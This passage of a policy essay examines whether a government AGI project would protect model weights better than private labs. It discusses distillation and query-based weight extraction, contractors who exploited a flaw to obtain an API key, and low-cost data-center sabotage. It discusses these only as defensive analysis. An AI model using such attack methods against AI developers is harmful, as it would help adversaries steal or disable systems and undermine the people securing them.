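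Lynn also said that foreign adversaries had taken thousands of files, including weapons blueprints, from the networks of the United States, its allies and its industry partners. That loss bears directly on the comparison with bombers and submarines. Lynn warned that defense contractors' networks were less well protected than the military's own. The Project might work through defense contracts, so the contractors' record matters as much as that of the most secret government sites.

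### Why nobody can work out a failure rate

The public record can't show how often classified systems fail. Until 1995 the public knew of only two Soviet spies at Los Alamos, Fuchs and Greenglass, according to *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes 2019). Hall's name came out after that, and historians confirmed Seborer's spying only in 2019. The FBI had found out about Seborer long before and kept it secret, according to an account carried by the History News Network. Anyone judging the laboratory's security from the public record in 1990, more than forty years after the war, would have missed half the spies now known.

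The recent cases have the opposite bias. We know about Snowden, Teixeira and the stolen CIA and NSA tools because somebody published the material. A spy working for China would try to keep the theft secret. The CIA's task force said of the agency's own loss that if the thief had worked for a hostile state and published nothing, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It added that the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems, which its operational units ran for themselves.

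Successful defenses are just as hard to count. When a security officer turns away a recruit or an air gap stops malware, the agency has good reasons to say nothing, and often it won't know that anything happened. Millions of Americans hold clearances, and most of them presumably never leak. A critic therefore can't conclude from a handful of famous cases that classified systems usually fail, nor can Aschenbrenner assume that the many secrets that have never appeared in public are safe.

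The cases are better evidence about how classified systems fail. At the NSA and the CIA, officials knew which precautions they needed, though they had not applied them to the computers that mattered. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that strong security is possible in principle, but makes it harder to justify his confidence in the people who would run that security.

### Guarding a model that people use

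A weapon design can spend most of its life in a vault, but an AI model is useful only while it runs on large clusters of chips, with engineers maintaining them and users sending it requests. The chips, the engineers and the users each give an attacker another way in. An attack through user requests has no real equivalent for a bomb. By asking a model enough questions, a rival can train a cheaper one to imitate it. This method, called distillation, produces an imperfect copy but doesn't require access to the weights. Feith's *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* cites a White House warning from April that foreign groups, mostly in China, were distilling American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

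Researchers have also recovered pieces of an OpenAI model's weights just by querying it. Sella Nevo contrasted this with cryptography, where decades of trial and error have shown that someone can use a secret key 100 million times without revealing it, an assurance nobody has for AI models.

The Project could avoid much of this by letting only cleared people use its best models, and Aschenbrenner expects military uses to come first and most civilian ones later. This restriction would give the Project a security advantage over a company that has to sell access. It would also keep the most capable AI from the public for as long as the emergency lasted. A government could impose the same restriction on a private lab.

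Staffing is the other big difference between running The Project and guarding a blueprint. Many leading researchers come from China, and security clearances are slow. Feith points out that lab employees travel, change jobs and publish their research. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would work for a startup instead. If The Project absorbed all the leading American labs, engineers would have fewer places to go, though some could still leave the country.

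Nevo thinks people exaggerate this problem. He called the idea of putting a whole lab in a SCIF "very, very far from what's actually being suggested", since the SL5 rules would confine only the few people who work directly on the weights. The government could clear those people first and let everyone else work under lighter rules. Aschenbrenner likewise guesses that only dozens of people need the details of any one algorithmic breakthrough, but he still wants all the researchers in a SCIF.

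This makes the clearance problem much smaller, at least for the weights. But someone like Fuchs would be in the small group, so that danger remains. The project would also have little time. Lynn complained in 2010 that the Pentagon took an average of 81 months to get a new computer system working after funding it, while Apple developed the iPhone in 24. The government can move far faster in an emergency, as it did at Los Alamos, but Aschenbrenner expects the project to start late. If it began in a panic, it might have to choose between waiting for background checks and giving people the weights before their checks were finished.

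## The view that government can secure the labs without running them

Some of that delay would come from setting up a new organization in an emergency. The government could instead leave the researchers at their companies and focus on protecting those companies. In the 2024 interview, Patel defended a version of this view. He wanted regulation to make the labs improve their security while they stayed private and sold AGI widely, so that ordinary businesses would benefit too. Labs would have to talk to Jake Sullivan, then the president's national security adviser, before launching their next training cluster. Several companies would still compete, and the government would be "involved in security".

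Aschenbrenner's minimum, in which intelligence agencies run the labs' security, is close to this view. He told Patel that they were really debating "the form of government involvement". When Patel said he would worry about a project that was directly part of the US military, Aschenbrenner asked whether Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's secret aircraft unit, was part of the military. Patel replied that even that arrangement would be bad for superintelligence.

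On preventing theft, Patel and Aschenbrenner differ mainly over who does the work. Under Patel's rules, labs would hire their own guards and engineers to meet a government standard, while under Aschenbrenner's minimum, government agencies would do the job themselves. Salt Typhoon is a warning about Patel's approach, because regulators left private phone companies to protect systems that mattered to national security. Aschenbrenner's approach depends on agencies such as the NSA, which was slow to apply its own rules against insiders.

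Most of the remaining disagreement between Patel and Aschenbrenner was about power. Patel feared giving superintelligence to an institution that already has a monopoly on violence, and he thought nationalization would be impossible to reverse. Aschenbrenner thought it crazier to bet on a chief executive's good character, and asked whether Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, would be the one to shut down Chinese data centers. Someone could accept either argument without believing that the government keeps secrets better than companies do.

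### One project or several

The remaining security question is whether the government should merge the labs or protect them separately. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note updated in 2025, compares the two options. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money than any one lab and probably access to the government's best protection.

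But a government project might also provoke China to attack harder and sooner, before the defenses were ready. It could grow large enough to have more attack surface than the labs it replaced, since every extra building or employee is another possible way in. Aschenbrenner imagines a core team of only a few hundred researchers, which would limit the risk from staff but not from the enormous data centers.

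The government could also "provide or mandate" strong security for several labs. Forethought thinks companies might pay to meet a very high standard themselves, because the profits from AGI would be so large. It concludes that merging the labs would make the weights harder to steal but also give China more reason to steal them, so the net effect is unclear. A merger would protect the weights more reliably from weaker thieves than from China, the attacker Aschenbrenner worries about most. Forethought leans against a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power, but with little confidence.

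One reply is that several labs are only as secure as the weakest of them. If China needs just one frontier model, it can try to steal from every lab and has to succeed only once. A merged project would also have one set of software to check instead of three somewhat different ones. Its security should therefore be compared with that of all the labs together, rather than with that of any single lab.

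Suppose, for illustration, that each of three labs has a 20 percent risk of having its weights stolen, and that these risks are independent. The chance that all three keep their weights secure is 0.8³, or about 51 percent, so the chance of at least one theft is about 49 percent. A single project would be safer only if its own risk of theft, under the heavier attack it draws, were below about 49 percent.

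That bar is probably too generous to the single project, because the labs' risks are unlikely to be independent. The labs buy similar hardware and use some of the same free software, so one flaw could expose them all. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that a single Taiwanese company makes 70 percent of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that supervise servers and run even when the servers are off. If the three labs always lost their weights together, the chance of any loss would be just 20 percent, and the project's risk would have to be lower than that.

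| Invented case | Chance that at least one lab loses its weights |
|---|---|
| Three labs at 20 percent each, independent | 49 percent |
| Three labs at 20 percent each, perfectly correlated | 20 percent |
| Government help cuts each lab to 5 percent, independent | 14 percent |
| Two labs at 5 percent and one at 50 percent, independent | 55 percent |

The last two rows show that government help could make three labs together safer than one poorly run project, but that a single careless lab would undo most of the benefit. The anonymous expert Aschenbrenner quoted thought a government project could reduce the risk to single digits. If that means 9 percent, three independent labs would each need a risk of about 3 percent to match it.

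This arithmetic gives every theft equal weight, which favors the single project. China might gain little by stealing from the third-best lab, especially if its own models were nearly as good. The government could therefore reserve the strictest protection for the labs with the most dangerous models.

It is also uncertain whether a national project would draw heavier attacks than private labs. Harris and Harris agree that China would notice such a project at once, because nobody could hide its energy use, and would try to disrupt it. But they expect sabotage to be just as likely if private companies get close to superintelligence on their own. If they are right, a national project adds danger mostly in the early years, when it would lead China to take the effort more seriously than it otherwise might.

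### What Gladstone's interviewees advised

Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, which studies the national security risks of AI. For the 2025 study, they spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, and researchers and executives at leading labs. They also toured a working data center with former special forces operators. They concluded that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab.

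A former defense official with long counterintelligence experience told the Harrises much the same. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone access and copy the weights of the lab's most valuable model. He said management had known about the flaws for months without fixing them, and he didn't know whether anyone had fixed them since. In the Harrises' earlier investigation, lab insiders had said that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

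These are serious allegations, but they come mostly from unnamed people, and the published study leaves out many details. The OpenAI flaws show only that a theft was possible. The insiders' claim about stolen weights would settle the matter if true, but the study doesn't name a model, a date or a thief that anyone could check. "Penetrated" could also mean anything from one informant to full access to the weights. The study is better evidence that the labs were easy targets than that China had already taken everything.

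Most of the energy, defense and national security specialists among the same interviewees, including some government officials, doubted that the government would run such a project well from day to day. They thought frontier AI moves too fast and needs quick decisions about people and money that the government isn't equipped to make. Harris and Harris propose a public-private partnership in which a government department provides high-level supervision and closely oversees security, while the labs supply the technical expertise. They want the government to pay for the security directly, since investors have little reason to.

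The proposal that government secure the labs without running them is close to both Patel's position and Aschenbrenner's joint venture. It also separates security from research, which the phrase "government project" tends to combine. An agency can be good at spotting foreign spies and bad at running AI research, in which case the government should take charge of security and leave the research to the labs.

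Even on security, Harris and Harris don't want the government to do everything its usual way. They say security clearances take far too long and miss useful information. One background-check expert told them that a criminal record in one county may go unnoticed if the person moves across the country. Harris and Harris recommend using private firms, which they think can vet people faster and better, and issuing an executive order to link the results to access.

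Private vetting would help with the shortage of cleared researchers, but it would recreate a weakness from the OPM breach. The second OPM hacker got in with a login from KeyPoint, a private vetting contractor. A company that vetted AI researchers would hold the same kind of damaging facts about them, so the government would have to protect the vetting firm as carefully as the lab.

Buildings may be harder to fix than staffing. Several teams studying whether an existing data center could be retrofitted to withstand a determined state had preliminarily concluded that it "isn't doable". One reason is that computers give off electromagnetic signals that an eavesdropper can read. Protecting against this requires space between the servers and the walls, which means a different layout. Another expert estimated that reaching even SL4, the second-highest security level, would take at least 18 months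 to two years and a massive investment.

A government that took over the labs in an emergency would inherit the same vulnerable buildings. Harris and Harris concede that a late project would have to retrofit them as best it could. Their finding is therefore a reason to start building secure data centers early, before anyone has decided who should own the models. It also weakens the case for waiting until AGI is close and then nationalizing.

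Those data centers are vulnerable to sabotage as well as theft. A special forces operator thought an attack costing under $20,000 could disable a key part of a $2 billion data center, and the center's security lead estimated that repairs would take six months to a year. The company would then have to stop work or move its models somewhere less secure. The cheapest versions of this attack have simple fixes, which a private owner could install if warned.

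### How secure the labs are now

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop cybercriminals but not state hackers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3.

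Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and an outside review could miss some protections. But in its August risk report, Anthropic had said that its safeguards were not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, or state hackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws. It said that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers and that it was investing heavily in becoming able to. Anthropic and its critics therefore agree that a top-priority Chinese operation could probably breach its defenses.

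The publicly known incidents are less dramatic than a theft of weights. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic discovered that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They used the key to access Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This access had been possible for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took weights or customer data.

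Chinese companies have also copied American models without breaking in. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six firms based in China had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported. Keeping the weights in a secure government facility would not have prevented this. The effort the firms put into distillation is weak evidence that they didn't already have the weights.

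The warning was a form of federal help, but the labs still seem to lack more important kinds. In 2025 Harris and Harris found that the labs were not getting regular threat intelligence, and recommended that the government provide it and that the NSA work directly with all of them. Mehta (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that, more than a year later, Rosen was still calling for the labs to have access to classified threat assessments and government expertise. This help would cost the government little and would not require it to own anything.

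Rosen also said the labs would have to isolate their systems, tighten their supply chains and restrict what staff can see, all of which could slow their research. That strengthens the case for imposing the same rules on every lab. Anne Neuberger, the former NSA official who described the agency's response to Snowden, thinks the labs could do much more and "should frankly be required to". Their record so far supports her, since they know about the gap and have the money to narrow it, yet remain well below the standard they say the threat demands.

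### The cryptography discoveries

The labs now hold dangerous secrets besides their models. Faisal reports that on December 2, 2026, the NSA warned that recent undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. According to Mehta, US officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that could break certain encryption standards.

A foreign government that stole these discoveries could in theory read large amounts of sensitive Western data. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, jointly urged organizations to switch as soon as possible to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

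This looks like the middle position in practice. Private companies made discoveries of great value to intelligence agencies, and the government learned enough to warn the public without taking the companies over. But according to the Financial Times, those companies can't reliably keep out state hackers. Aschenbrenner could fairly say that he had secrets like these in mind.

### Whether anything like The Project exists

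No government AGI project exists as of December 2026. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. But the leading labs remain separate, competing private companies, and their researchers have not moved to a common secure site.

Aschenbrenner predicted a project by 2027 or 2028, so the absence of one in 2026 doesn't show that he was wrong. He told Patel he expected the government to respond as it had to COVID, late and with a chaotic crash program, once the danger was obvious. His prediction that the labs would still be insecure at this stage has held up well.

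Forethought disputes that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs could reduce the number of projects without leaving only one, and antitrust law discourages monopolies. The government could get heavily involved through defense contracts and partnerships while several companies continued their own projects. Aschenbrenner also expects contracts and partnerships, so those alone would not show which forecast was right. The clearest sign that he was right would be the government combining the leading labs' researchers and computers in one effort, which it has not done.
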